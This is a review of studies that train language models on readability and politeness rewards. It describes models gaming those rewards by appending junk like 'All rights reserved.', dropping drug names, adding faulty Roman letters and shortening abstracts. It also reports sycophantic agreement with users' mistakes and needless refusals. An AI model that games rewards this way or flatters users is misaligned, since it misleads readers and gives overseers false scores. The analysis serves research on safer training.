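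Other rewards aim for a particular level and penalize text that is too easy as well as text that is too hard. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, subtract one point for every grade between an answer and grade 6, in either direction. Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023), in *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, introduced a bell-shaped version:

reward = exp(−(score − target)² ÷ (2 × width²))

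The reward is 1 for a text exactly at the target, 0.61 for a text one width away, 0.14 at two widths, and 0.01 at three. Small misses reduce the reward only slightly, but the curve is almost flat far from the target, so making a very hard text slightly easier adds almost nothing to its reward.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-RLRC-LaySum at BioLaySumm*, adopted the bell for lay summaries of biomedical papers, but the formula they print is one minus the bell. It gives 0 to a summary at the target and nearly 1 to a summary far away from it. This table applies each shape to the same five drafts, with a target of grade 6, a width of two grades and a pass mark of 8:

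| Grade of draft | Raw score | Pass mark | Distance from target | Bell | Bell as Ji and colleagues print it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −14 | 0 | −8 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −10 | 0 | −4 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 8 | −8 | 1 | −2 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 6 | −6 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −4 | 1 | −2 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

A model trained on the values in the last column would learn to avoid the level its developers wanted. Ji and colleagues describe their reward as strongly penalizing departures from the target, so the error may be only in the printed equation. Their results don't show which version they used, because the reward seems to have had very little effect. After training, the summaries averaged a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 12.70, against 12.84 for the plain version of the same summarizer. The Coleman-Liau grade rose slightly, and LENS, a learned measure of simplification quality, fell from 64.2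 to 58.1. Either version of the bell curve would produce a weak effect if most summaries started far from the target, where both curves are flat.

The abstract of the same paper reports a 20% improvement in readability. That figure compares the system with a Gemini model whose summaries averaged grade 16.04. Without a readability reward, the summarizer's output was already more than three grades easier than Gemini's, so the reward accounts for very little of the 20%.

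### News summaries written to order

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a summarizer that could write at any requested Flesch Reading Ease score. They first trained Flan-T5-Large, a small Google model, on human-written summaries. Each summary came with an instruction stating its own score, such as "with a readability level of 62", so that the model could learn to associate the number with a style. They then trained the model with PPO, drawing target scores at random and using the bell-shaped reward with a width of 10 points.

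The first stage, training on examples, matters because the bell-shaped reward curve is nearly flat far from the target. When asked for a score of 90, the model trained only on examples missed by 22.5 points on average, and a miss of that size receives a reward of 0.08. If it had started 40 points away, it would have received 0.0003 and had almost nothing to learn from.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked people what they thought of the results. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw three summaries of the same article at a time and picked the most and least readable, or the most and least informative. The researchers turned these choices into ratings much like those of chess players, with everyone starting at 25. The table compares the model before and after reinforcement learning:

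| Requested Reading Ease | Actual Reading Ease | Readability rating | Informativeness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 67.6 → 77.8 | 33.4 → 34.7 | 21.2 → 7.9 |
| 70 | 57.7 → 64.7 | 23.3 → 31.1 | 29.0 → 21.8 |
| 50 | 48.4 → 53.5 | 22.8 → 29.5 | 31.9 → 23.7 |
| 30 | 41.1 → 43.8 | 25.4 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 26.1 |

The top row is worrying because training raised the formula's score by ten points, but people noticed hardly any difference in readability and found the summaries much less informative. The readability ratings have standard deviations of a little over 2, so a change of 1.3 could easily be chance. The informativeness rating of 7.9 is by far the lowest of any version in the study.

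The middle rows show better results for the method. People found those summaries clearly more readable after training, though the formula's score rose by only five to seven points. They also found the summaries less informative, which may partly explain the improvement, since a summary with less information is easier to read.

Another of the paper's methods shows how loosely the readability score and people's opinions are connected. The researchers had a program look ahead while the model wrote, instead of training the model further. At each step, the program drafted 20 more tokens, calculated the readability of the result and favoured tokens that led toward the target score. This was slow, but it missed the target by only 4.5 points on average, compared with 11.8 for reinforcement learning. At a target of 90, it raised Reading Ease from 67.6 to 83.2, but people's readability rating did not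 improve, going from 33.4 to 30.4.

As a safeguard, Ribeiro and colleagues mixed the readability reward with a measure of how closely the summary matched the article, giving that measure about a third of the weight during reinforcement learning. This raised the similarity to human-written summaries slightly, from 0.869 to 0.877, but weakened control over the reading level. The score from a separate factual consistency checker barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.65. The researchers didn't ask people to rate these versions, so nobody knows whether the mixed reward would have made the easiest summaries more informative.

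### Scientific abstracts and the raw ARI score

Wang and colleagues turned to rewards because they lacked examples simple enough for imitation to work well. They had 3,430 abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, each paired with a "significance statement" that its authors had written for scientists in other fields. These statements are barely easier to read than the abstracts, with an average ARI of 18.1 against 18.9. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to imitate the statements, its rewrites scored 15.5, which is still college level. Most of that gain came from shorter sentences.

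Researchers rewarded the model for a low Automated Readability Index (ARI). In pilot runs, its outputs became very compressed summaries, sometimes only one sentence long. ARI depends on the average number of characters per word and words per sentence, so the number of sentences doesn't itself affect the score. A ten-word sentence averaging 4.5 characters per word gets a grade of 4.8, whether it summarizes the whole study or only states its topic.

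The reported version is a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the training went wrong. It lowered the average ARI from 15.5 to 12.6. Shorter sentences produced roughly two thirds of the improvement. Average sentence length fell from 20.6 words to 16.4, which accounts for 2.1 grades at the ARI formula's rate of half a grade per word. Average word length fell from 5.2 characters to 5.0, which accounts for about 0.9. The words did not become more common by a statistically significant amount, and many technical terms remained.

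### Separate rewards for words and sentences

Wang and colleagues then split the formula in two, so that they could choose the weights:

reward = 4.0 × familiarity of words − 0.2 × words per sentence

The program measures a word's familiarity by how often it appears in English Wikipedia, on a logarithmic scale. "Big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3, so "big" is about 90 times as common. For rare words, a small statistical model estimates the frequency from the spelling. The program then subtracts 10 from each score and sets negative results to zero, so "big" counts as 1.8 and "colossal" as 0. With these weights, cutting the average sentence by ten words earns 2 points, and so does replacing words with ones about 1.6 times as common.

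They trained four models with different weights on sentence length. The table gives the lowest and highest of these next to the starting model and the one trained on ARI:

| Model | ARI | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Words per sentence | Characters per word | Word frequency, relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15.5 | 16.5 | 20.6 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Rewarded for low ARI | 12.6 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
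| Separate rewards, length weight 0.05 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Separate rewards, length weight 0.2 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 17.7 | 4.9 | 1.6 |

The last model reached about the same ARI as the one trained on ARI directly, but half of its improvement came from easier words. The model with the lowest weight wrote slightly longer sentences, and its whole improvement came from easier words. Duffy and U'Ren's recruits gained from easier words but not from shorter sentences, so this model might well be the most useful to readers despite its worse score. Wang and colleagues call the 12.5 model their best because they ranked the models by ARI.

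The paper describes the result as bringing abstracts from postgraduate to high-school level. That is true by ARI, but by Flesch-Kincaid the same texts are at grade 14.0, which is college level on the scale the paper uses.

Splitting the reward made training steadier, but the models learned to exploit it by ending abstracts with phrases such as "All rights reserved." and "(show more)". If an abstract has five sentences averaging 20 words, adding "All rights reserved." brings the average down to 17.2. This lowers ARI by more than a grade and raises the split reward by nearly 0.6 points, but doesn't help the reader. When the researchers raised the weight on sentence length to 0.5, these endings appeared within a few hundred rounds and the training collapsed, much as it had with ARI.

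The starting model already produced one of the endings, "(PsycINFO Database Record)", occasionally, presumably because its training data included web pages containing the phrase. Training on the readability score made it more frequent. As with a full stop before "and", the starting model probably already gave the phrase a high enough probability that the KL penalty on it was small.

Wang and colleagues did use a KL penalty, and a small program adjusted its strength during training. They set the target for drift from the starting model at 8 units. At that level, an output is typically about 3,000 times as likely under the new model as under the starting one, or about 6% more likely per token in a text of 135 tokens. If the drift exceeded the target, the program raised the penalty's strength by at most 0.2% per update, and never above 0.25. At the target drift, the penalty could therefore take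 at most 2 points off a text's reward, which a model could recover by cutting ten words from its average sentence.

They also tried an extra reward to discourage the junk. A stock ending uses easier or harder words than the science around it, so they measured how much word familiarity varied from sentence to sentence. A value above about 0.6 meant that junk was accumulating. The measure worked as a warning sign, but rewarding the model for keeping it low had limited success. They suspect the signal was too indirect for the model to learn from.

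In run after run, readability scores on held-out abstracts improved, levelled off and then changed abruptly as the text deteriorated. The researchers kept the copy of the model from just before that change, chosen for its balance of ARI and similarity in meaning. This method depends on someone checking the outputs, because a developer who saw only the rising reward would continue training.

Three of the authors checked 5% of the outputs by hand, or ten abstracts per model. They found no invented facts in that sample, though they saw some in less formal checks of models trained for too long. They counted a stray "All rights reserved." as acceptable. They found it hard to judge accuracy outside their own fields. For example, one model changed a statement that zinc "inhibits the outward movement of the voltage sensor" in a cell channel to say that it "prevents the channel's parts from moving".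 They couldn't tell whether dropping "outward" made the statement false, and gave priority to the general sense.

Checking ten abstracts can catch a gross failure but not much else. If a model distorted one abstract in ten, a sample of ten would include no distorted abstracts about a third of the time. No one from the intended audience, people without a college degree, read any of the texts.

### Health answers near sixth grade

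The Qiu and colleagues reward covers more ground. They trained three small models to answer health questions from the public, using 36,060 questions without reference answers and this formula:

reward = −(distance from grade 6 + share of technical terms + 50 if the answer is useless)

The technical terms come from a list of 2,058 entries in a Harvard medical dictionary. If their share is in percentage points, as the formula suggests, each extra point lowers the reward as much as being one grade off target. For the last part of the reward, a language model judges whether each answer says anything useful. This mostly rule-based reward needed that judge to prevent the most obvious way to game it, which is to give answers like "I can only provide general information" that are easy to read and have no technical terms.

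The researchers also tried a variant of GRPO that gives each token of a technical term three times the weight of an ordinary token when it distributes the technical-term part of the reward. For example, a 50-token answer with two technical tokens has a penalty of 4. If the average penalty in its group is 5, each ordinary token gets a penalty of 3.7, which is better than average, so training makes it more likely. Each technical token gets a penalty of 11.1, so training makes it less likely, even though the answer as a whole was better than average.

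Averaged over the models and question types, this variant cut the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 41.4% and the share of technical terms by 73.3%. To measure the effect on content, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to help write a multiple-choice question for each of 533 test questions. GPT-4o-mini was told to answer using only the trained model's text, and to respond that it didn't know if the answer wasn't there. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly for two of the three trained models. The last column is the average over the four question types, weighted by the number of questions in each.

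| Model | Advice | Facts | Definitions | Reasons | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 72.3 | 71.6 | 91.0 | 76.8 | 75.6 |
| Llama, asked for plain language | 73.0 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 82.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama, trained on the reward | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.1 | 75.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 85.5 | 79.3 | 92.5 | 86.2 | 84.6 |
| Qwen, asked for plain language | 69.8 | 69.2 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 74.1 |
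| Qwen, trained on the reward | 75.5 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 79.5 |

Accuracy fell in all eight cells compared with the untrained models. For one model, a five-point drop on 533 questions is close to what chance could produce, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in every cell. Accuracy fell most for advice, which is the part of a health answer that people act on. It dropped 7.5 points with Llama and ten with Qwen.

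Training was not clearly better than a prompt asking for short answers in simple terms at a fifth-grade level. With Llama, the prompt worked better than training because its answers kept more of the information and were about as close to the target, at grades 5.2 to 6.6. With Qwen, the prompt overshot to grades between 3.6 and 5.0 and lost more information than training did. In both cases, the trained models used far fewer technical terms. A developer would want to try the prompt first, since it requires no training.

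In one of the paper's examples, the original model listed the main kinds of cholesterol drugs, including statins, bile-acid sequestrants, fibrates, niacin and PCSK9 inhibitors. The trained model kept statins and merged the rest into one vague sentence. This change raises the reward because each drug name is a long word and probably a technical term. But the missing names were the useful part of the answer for a patient who can't take statins.

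The check for useless answers doesn't catch this, because an answer that mentions statins is useful. In the Google trial, the rewrites that helped people most kept technical terms and explained them. But this reward penalizes a term equally whether or not an explanation follows, so a model gets the smallest penalty by leaving the term out.

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy measures whether the information is in the text, not whether a patient would understand it. Someone who gets lost in a full list of drug classes may learn less from it than from one clear sentence about statins. The study didn't test human readers, so it doesn't show how often simpler wording made up for the lost detail.

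### A Japanese score that rewards Roman letters

Ichihara and Jinnai (2025), in *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, trained a model to translate English into easy Japanese, which helps children and foreign residents follow emergency announcements. They combined two rewards: BLEURT, a learned score that compares a translation with a human one, and jReadability, a readability formula for Japanese.

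With ordinary GRPO, jReadability rose from 0.70 to 0.86 while BLEURT fell from 0.66 to 0.63. Some of the gain was fake. In one example the model translated a sentence about turning old ideas into new ones to solve problems, and then added a version in Roman letters, as if to show the pronunciation. (It was wrong: the first word should have been *furui*, not *koroi*.) Another model in the study produced the identical Japanese sentence without the addition, which allows an exact comparison:

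| Output | jReadability | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| The Japanese sentence | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| The same sentence plus faulty Roman letters | 1.00 | 0.72 |

jReadability is designed for Japanese text and tends to give higher scores to anything else. No one checking a Japanese schoolbook would have noticed this. Reinforcement learning exposed it because the training process tries many odd outputs and reinforces the ones that score highly.

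Ichihara and Jinnai also prove why GRPO tends to concentrate on one reward when it adds several together. If the rewards vary independently, the correlation between each one and the advantage that drives learning is

its standard deviation ÷ √(sum of the squared standard deviations of all the rewards)

Suppose the standard deviation among drafts is 0.12 for readability and 0.05 for translation quality. If the two scores are uncorrelated and added with equal weights, the total reward has a standard deviation of √(0.12² + 0.05²) = 0.13. The total then has a correlation of 0.92 with readability and 0.38 with quality, so training mostly improves the score that is easier to change, despite the equal weights.

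Their remedy adjusts the weights during training. For each reward, a program fits a straight line through the recent values to see how fast it is rising. It then multiplies the reward's weight by exp(−η × slope), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This shifts weight from fast-rising rewards to those that are rising slowly or falling. For example, if two rewards have weights of 0.5 each and slopes of +0.2 and −0.1, then with η at 1 their new weights are 0.43 and 0.57.

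On average, the program gave 69% of the weight to translation quality and 31% to readability. BLEURT stayed at its starting value of 0.66, and jReadability still rose to 0.80. GPT-4o-mini preferred these translations to the ordinary GRPO ones 74.5% of the time, but no people compared them.

The method reduces the reward for using Roman letters but doesn't fix the flaw in the score, and some of the rise from 0.70 to 0.80 could come from that flaw. A program that deleted or rejected non-Japanese characters before scoring would have prevented this. Part of the method's benefit may come just from giving translation quality more weight, which a developer could do by hand.

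Reweighting didn't always help. On a Japanese simplification task where the two rewards hardly conflict, both methods gave almost the same scores. On advertisements, the company's click-prediction model scored the reweighted ads higher 72% of the time when the ads had to include keywords, but scored the ordinary ads higher 75% of the time when keywords weren't required.

The advertising work used a simpler safeguard. Small programs checked each ad for length, brackets and repeated symbols, and deducted a point for each failure. Without these checks, a model trained with ordinary GRPO stopped writing the five ads that each prompt asked for, because it could score well on variety with fewer. With them, it wrote five every time. Such checks suit requirements that a program can verify completely, such as a character limit, but not requirements such as explaining why the bank said no.

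### Choosing an extra reward and limiting deletion

A developer can also test a candidate reward before training on it. *ALARM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a narrower reward to a main reward, which is a model trained on human preferences. To choose the narrower reward, the researchers had a model answer each training question twice, once by always taking the most likely token and once by drawing tokens at random. They then counted how often the main reward gave one answer the higher score and the candidate gave the other the higher score. For long answers to factual questions, they tried relevance, completeness, length and factual accuracy. They chose factual accuracy because it disagreed with the main reward least often.

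The extra reward also applies only if an answer's main reward is above a threshold, which about 30% of answers reach at the start. Used this way, a readability score would add reward only to answers that were already good, so a one-sentence abstract wouldn't gain anything from its short words. GPT-3.5 preferred the model trained with this threshold to one trained on the main reward alone 59% of the time, but preferred it to one trained on factual accuracy alone only 49% of the time. For these questions, the choice of reward therefore seems to have mattered more than the threshold.

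The test can miss problems with a readability reward because it uses answers that the model writes before training, when short sentences and good answers may go together quite well. Wang and colleagues' model had trained on the reward for a while before it learned to raise its score by ending with "All rights reserved."

Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026), in *RLDE*, took a more restrictive approach, in which the model edits an existing text in steps instead of writing a new one. At each step it can insert, delete or replace a passage, or leave the text alone. A separate language model, which the training doesn't change, supplies any new wording. The reward adds up improvements in Flesch Reading Ease, grammar and perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to a language model. Each step is recorded, so a person can see which edit raised the score.

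The obvious danger is that the model learns to delete text, since cutting a subordinate clause shortens the sentence and often removes long words. According to Parkar and colleagues, an earlier simplification system by Yanamoto and colleagues had learned to erase text for this reason. Parkar and colleagues added separate penalties for changing the length and changing the meaning. To measure changes in meaning, a model called SBERT turns the text before and after editing into lists of numbers, which are similar when the meanings are similar.

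On essays, mostly by learners of English, Reading Ease rose from 49.8 to 59.4, just short of the 60 that Flesch set as the minimum for plain English. The edited texts kept 93% of the meaning, compared with 62% without the similarity penalty. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a safeguard works, because it compares the same system with and without one. However, if the 93% comes from the same kind of similarity score as the penalty, the model was trained on the kind of measure used to test it. Human raters provided a separate check, giving the edits 4.9 out of 5 for preserving meaning and 4.4 for quality.

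A similarity score may still miss a small change that matters. "You may appeal within 30 days" and "You may appeal within 60 days" differ by only one number, but a reader who is told 60 days when the limit is 30 could miss the deadline. This is a greater risk in loan letters than in learners' essays, which rarely depend on such details.

Most of these safeguards deal with one particular failure, and none of them tests whether a reader understands the text:

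| Failure | Cause | Safeguard tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts shrink to as little as one sentence (Wang and colleagues) | ARI ignores missing content | Separate rewards, with little weight on sentence length | Steadier training, but collapse when the weight reached 0.5 |
| Junk endings such as "All rights reserved." (Wang and colleagues) | Very short sentences lower the average | Reward for even word difficulty; stopping early | Limited success from the reward; stopping early needed close watching |
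| Easy summaries say too little (Ribeiro and colleagues) | Details tend to need longer words and sentences | Adding a measure of similarity to the article | Slightly closer to human summaries, with looser control of reading level |
| Drug classes disappear (Qiu and colleagues) | Every technical term costs points, explained or not | Language-model check for useless answers | Aimed at empty answers, so incomplete ones can pass |
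| Faulty Roman letters after Japanese text (Ichihara and Jinnai) | The formula overrates non-Japanese characters | Automatic reweighting | Translation quality recovered, but the flaw in the formula remained |
| Deleted passages (Parkar and colleagues) | Cutting clauses and long words raises Reading Ease | Penalties for changes in meaning and length | 93% of meaning kept, against 62% without the guard |

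## What happens when a model is trained on a politeness score

Models trained on readability scores tend to leave out content. With a politeness score, the risk is that the model learns to agree with users, because agreeing is often the easiest way to sound polite. Few of the relevant experiments used a politeness score as the reward, so this section also draws on studies of related traits and on theory.

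### A classifier's probability as the reward

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, wanted a chatbot that replies politely, but they had no pairs of polite and ordinary replies to learn from. They had 245,000 short exchanges from film scripts and, separately, the rated requests in the Stanford Politeness Corpus. They trained a politeness classifier on the requests and used it to reward a small dialogue model that read two lines of a script and wrote the third. The model learned by minimising this loss:

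L = L_ML + β × L_RL

The first part is ordinary imitation, which makes the real third line more likely. The second part uses a reply that the model draws at random:

L_RL = −(R − 0.5) × log(probability of the reply)

R is the classifier's probability that the reply is polite. Training makes a reply with an R of 0.9 more likely and one with an R of 0.2 less likely, and has no effect on one with an R of exactly 0.5. Niu and Bansal set β at 2. The imitation part acts much like a KL penalty because it keeps pulling the model back toward real dialogue.

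Their two other methods used no reward. Label fine-tuning put a label in front of each training example to indicate how polite the scripted reply was, so that a user could later request a polite one. Fusion averaged the dialogue model's word probabilities with those of a second model, which had learned only from polite lines and couldn't see the conversation. For comparison, they also tried picking a polite line from the scripts and picking one of ten stock phrases, such as "thanks." and "no problem." Two people rated each method's replies to 300 conversations on five-point scales:

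| Method | Politeness | Dialogue quality | Classifier's average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue model alone | 3.11 | 3.42 | 0.49 |
| Politeness reward | 3.50 | 3.54 | 0.61 |
| Label fine-tuning | 3.63 | 3.39 | 0.72 |
| Fusion | 3.23 | 3.05 | 0.61 |
| Polite line from the scripts | 3.57 | 3.15 | 0.88 |
| Ten stock phrases | 3.66 | 2.99 | 0.93 |

The reward made replies more polite with no measurable loss of quality. Label fine-tuning did about as well, since neither the difference in politeness nor its small drop in quality was statistically significant. Fusion was worse in both politeness and quality.

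The classifier's probability rose only from 0.49 to 0.61, so the reward had a fairly small effect on the model, which may be why it did no harm. Stronger training could push the model toward stock phrases, since answering everything with "thanks." would earn nearly the maximum reward. The stock phrases had the highest politeness ratings and the highest classifier score, but the worst dialogue quality.

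The fixed 0.5 in the formula may have helped prevent this. Niu and Bansal got worse results when they replaced it with the score of the model's own most likely reply, so that only a politer reply counted as an improvement. They suspect that this approach pushes for as much politeness as possible and usually ends in "a few very generic and very polite responses", though they give no figures. GRPO also uses a moving standard, the average of the group. A specific and friendly reply that scores 0.7 always becomes more likely under the fixed standard, but it becomes less likely in a GRPO group that averages 0.8.

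The classifier also made mistakes on film dialogue, which is very different from requests between Wikipedia editors. It gave "they were in a car accident" a politeness score of 0.10 and "excuse me, does that flask belong to this man?" a score of 0.03. Because it scored only the reply, even an accurate classifier would have missed when a reply didn't fit the line before it. When one line described a man's lips twisting into a smile, the trained model answered "your lips are so beautiful", complimenting the wrong person.

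### Polite phrases without a politeness reward

Chatbots can become more polite even when nobody rewards politeness. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained chatbots on about 45,000 recorded exchanges with people. The rewards included asking questions, sounding positive, making the user laugh and avoiding repetition. After training, they noticed that the chatbots had become more polite, cheerful and supportive, so they drew up lists of phrases and counted them to measure the change. The politeness list included "please", "thanks", "no worries" and "have a great day".

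People didn't rate the trained chatbots higher than the untrained one. They rated each chatbot on five seven-point scales, including quality, diversity and empathy. The untrained chatbot's ratings totaled 16.0, and those of the best chatbot trained on the combined rewards totaled 12.2. The trained chatbots also repeated themselves more.

The researchers then trained chatbots on one reward at a time. The chatbot rewarded for its own positive tone had the lowest total, 12.1. People found it about as empathetic as the untrained chatbot (3.2 against 3.1) but much less varied (1.9 against 4.1). The one rewarded for avoiding repetition had the highest total of this group, 15.5. Positive tone differs from politeness, but a program can score either from the chatbot's words alone, so rewarding only politeness may cause similar problems.

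The reward for questions is the closest in the study to a count of polite phrases. A reply earned half a point each for a question word and a question mark. Without a KL penalty, the chatbot exploited this by asking question after question, including "where did you say to me?" With a penalty, the language became more plausible, but the replies could still be empty. When asked "hey, what's up?", one chatbot didn't answer the question but wished the user a great day and all the best, a reply that contains a phrase from the politeness list.

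### Four scores from one trained model

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, made politeness one of four rewards. They trained a small language model to score answers from 0 to 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, using about 7,000 labelled examples. They then used GRPO to train three sizes of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on the average of the four scores. The prompts were attempts to get the model to say something harmful. The table gives the scores before and after training:

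| Parameters | Politeness | Meaningfulness | Actionability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.70 |
| 7 billion | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.62 → 0.82 |
| 14 billion | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.67 → 0.85 |

All twelve scores rose, and safety rose most. But the model that produced these scores also supplied the reward, so the increases don't establish that readers would find the answers more polite. In the only independent check, three people compared the seven-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 prompts before and after training. They preferred the trained version 72% of the time and the original 10% of the time. They didn't judge politeness separately, and with prompts like these they may simply have preferred a refusal to a harmful answer.

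Refusals also make the politeness gain harder to interpret. Li and colleagues warn that if their annotators tended to rate any refusal as polite and safe, the model could learn to refuse too often. They saw a little of this when they replaced the four scores with one combined score. The smallest model became safer, but its meaningfulness score fell by 0.02 and it refused more often than necessary.

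One example from Li and colleagues shows how a learned politeness score can differ from a phrase count. Asked for a bomb recipe, the original model apologised and said it couldn't help. The trained model used the same words, then added that the request violated guidelines and offered help with other topics. They say their scoring model would rate the second answer as more polite. But if "I'm sorry" is the only marker counted, the politeness density falls from 22% to 8%, because the second answer is nearly three times as long.

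### Politeness, warmth and sycophancy

Politeness is a matter of manner, such as thanking someone or softening a request. Warmth is expressed care for the other person. Sycophancy means agreeing with people or flattering them against the evidence. Suppose a mortgage applicant wrongly believes that the bank refused them because they had checked their own credit score. These replies separate the three:

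- "Thank you for asking. Checking your own score doesn't affect an application." This is polite but not especially warm.
- "That letter must have been hard to read. Checking your score didn't cause it, though." This is warm, and it still corrects the mistake.
- "Yeah, it was the credit check." This is sycophantic, though it is neither polite nor warm.

The three can occur separately, but they may go together in practice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this for warmth. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewrites: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o itself. This is supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward, so the results are only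 indirect evidence about politeness rewards.

The original and warm models answered the same questions from four tests, 500 from each except the one on conspiracy theories, which has only 125. The warm models made more errors on all four:

| Test | Subject | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
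| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training raised them by 7.4 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, which is above the average for any of the four tests. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief. The gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

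Several controls suggest that warmth itself caused most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but the average effect was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. In the most telling control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

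Warmth in the study included "validating language", which is close to agreement, so the models may have learned to validate the user's beliefs along with their feelings. A reward for "please" and "thank you" wouldn't directly encourage that, so its effect on accuracy could be much smaller. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm reduces its accuracy, and they suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together.

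### Sparing feelings and giving information

People face the same conflict when a friend asks what they thought of a bad cake. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, use a model from psychology that turns the choice into a sum:

value of a remark = a × information + b × kindness + c × impression

Information is the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out the speaker's true opinion. Kindness is the number of stars, from one to five, that the listener will think the cake got. Impression is how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The speaker is more likely to choose a remark with a higher total value.

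Here is an example with invented numbers for a cake that deserves one star, leaving out impression:

| Remark | Chance the listener infers one star | Stars the listener expects | Value with equal weights | Value with kindness halved | Value with information halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 1.09 |
| "It wasn't amazing" | 30% | 2.4 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
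| "It was amazing" | 1% | 4.8 | 0.19 | −2.21 | 2.50 |

When kindness and information have equal weight, the evasive remark scores best, and people who want to be both kind and informative tend to choose remarks like it. Giving kindness less weight favours the blunt truth, and giving information less weight favours the lie. A politeness score computed from the words alone can't include the information term, because that term depends on what the speaker thought of the cake.

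Murthy and colleagues had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI choose from eight remarks in such scenarios. When the models were instructed to make someone feel good rather than be informative, the weight on information fell and the weight on impression rose in all three families. The models shifted more than people given the same goals. The researchers had predicted this pattern as a sign of sycophancy, but haven't yet checked it against models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

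The researchers also tracked two smaller open-weight models as they were trained on general human or machine preferences. Both models put more weight on information when the preference data emphasised truthfulness and following instructions than when it emphasised being helpful and harmless. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data.

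Whether a politeness reward would make a model more sycophantic depends partly on something a developer can measure in advance. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that optimising a reward makes a trait more common when the trait goes with high reward among the starting model's outputs. For light training with a KL penalty of strength β, the change is approximately

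change in how common the trait is = covariance of the trait and the reward ÷ β

Training on a politeness score makes a model agree with a user's mistake more often when drafts that agree with it score higher on average than drafts that correct it. Under stronger training, rare drafts with extreme scores can reverse this effect.

Suppose 30% of a model's drafts agree with a mistake and score 0.9 for politeness, while the other 70% correct it and are still fairly polite, scoring 0.7. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2 ÷ β), where 0.2 is the difference between the two scores. With β at 0.2, agreement rises from 30% to 54%, and with β at 0.05, it rises to 96%.

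Shapira and colleagues measured how public reward models trained on human preferences score answers that agree with a user's mistake and answers that correct it. For each question containing a mistake, they compared 64 answers of each kind. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of several drafts, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. They didn't test a politeness score, but a developer could run the same comparison with one before training.

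A phrase count could easily produce such a gap. Suppose an applicant wrongly thinks they can reapply next week. The reply "Yes, that's right. Thank you for asking!" has a politeness density of 29%, while "Thank you for asking. You actually have to wait 90 days before you can apply again." has a density of 12.5%, because the correction takes more words.

### Formulaic thanks and needless hedging

None of these experiments used a count of polite phrases as the reward, so the failures that such a count seems likely to cause are still predictions. The prediction with the most support is that a model would overuse formulaic thanks, because Niu and Bansal's stock phrases got the lowest quality ratings, but nobody measured how often a trained model used such phrases. Niu and Bansal also point out that some questions leave little room for courtesy. The natural answer to "What's your name?" is a name,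 but a phrase count would give a higher score to an answer that starts with "Thanks for asking!"

None of these training experiments measured needless hedging either. Zhao and Hawkins found that language models hedged even when they had good news, but those were general-purpose models, so a politeness reward can't be assumed to be the cause. The prediction also depends on how politeness is scored. Requests with hedges had only slightly above-average politeness ratings in the Stanford corpus, so a classifier trained on those ratings would probably encourage thanks much more than hedges. But a phrase list that includes hedges gives each word in a hedge the same weight as a word of thanks.

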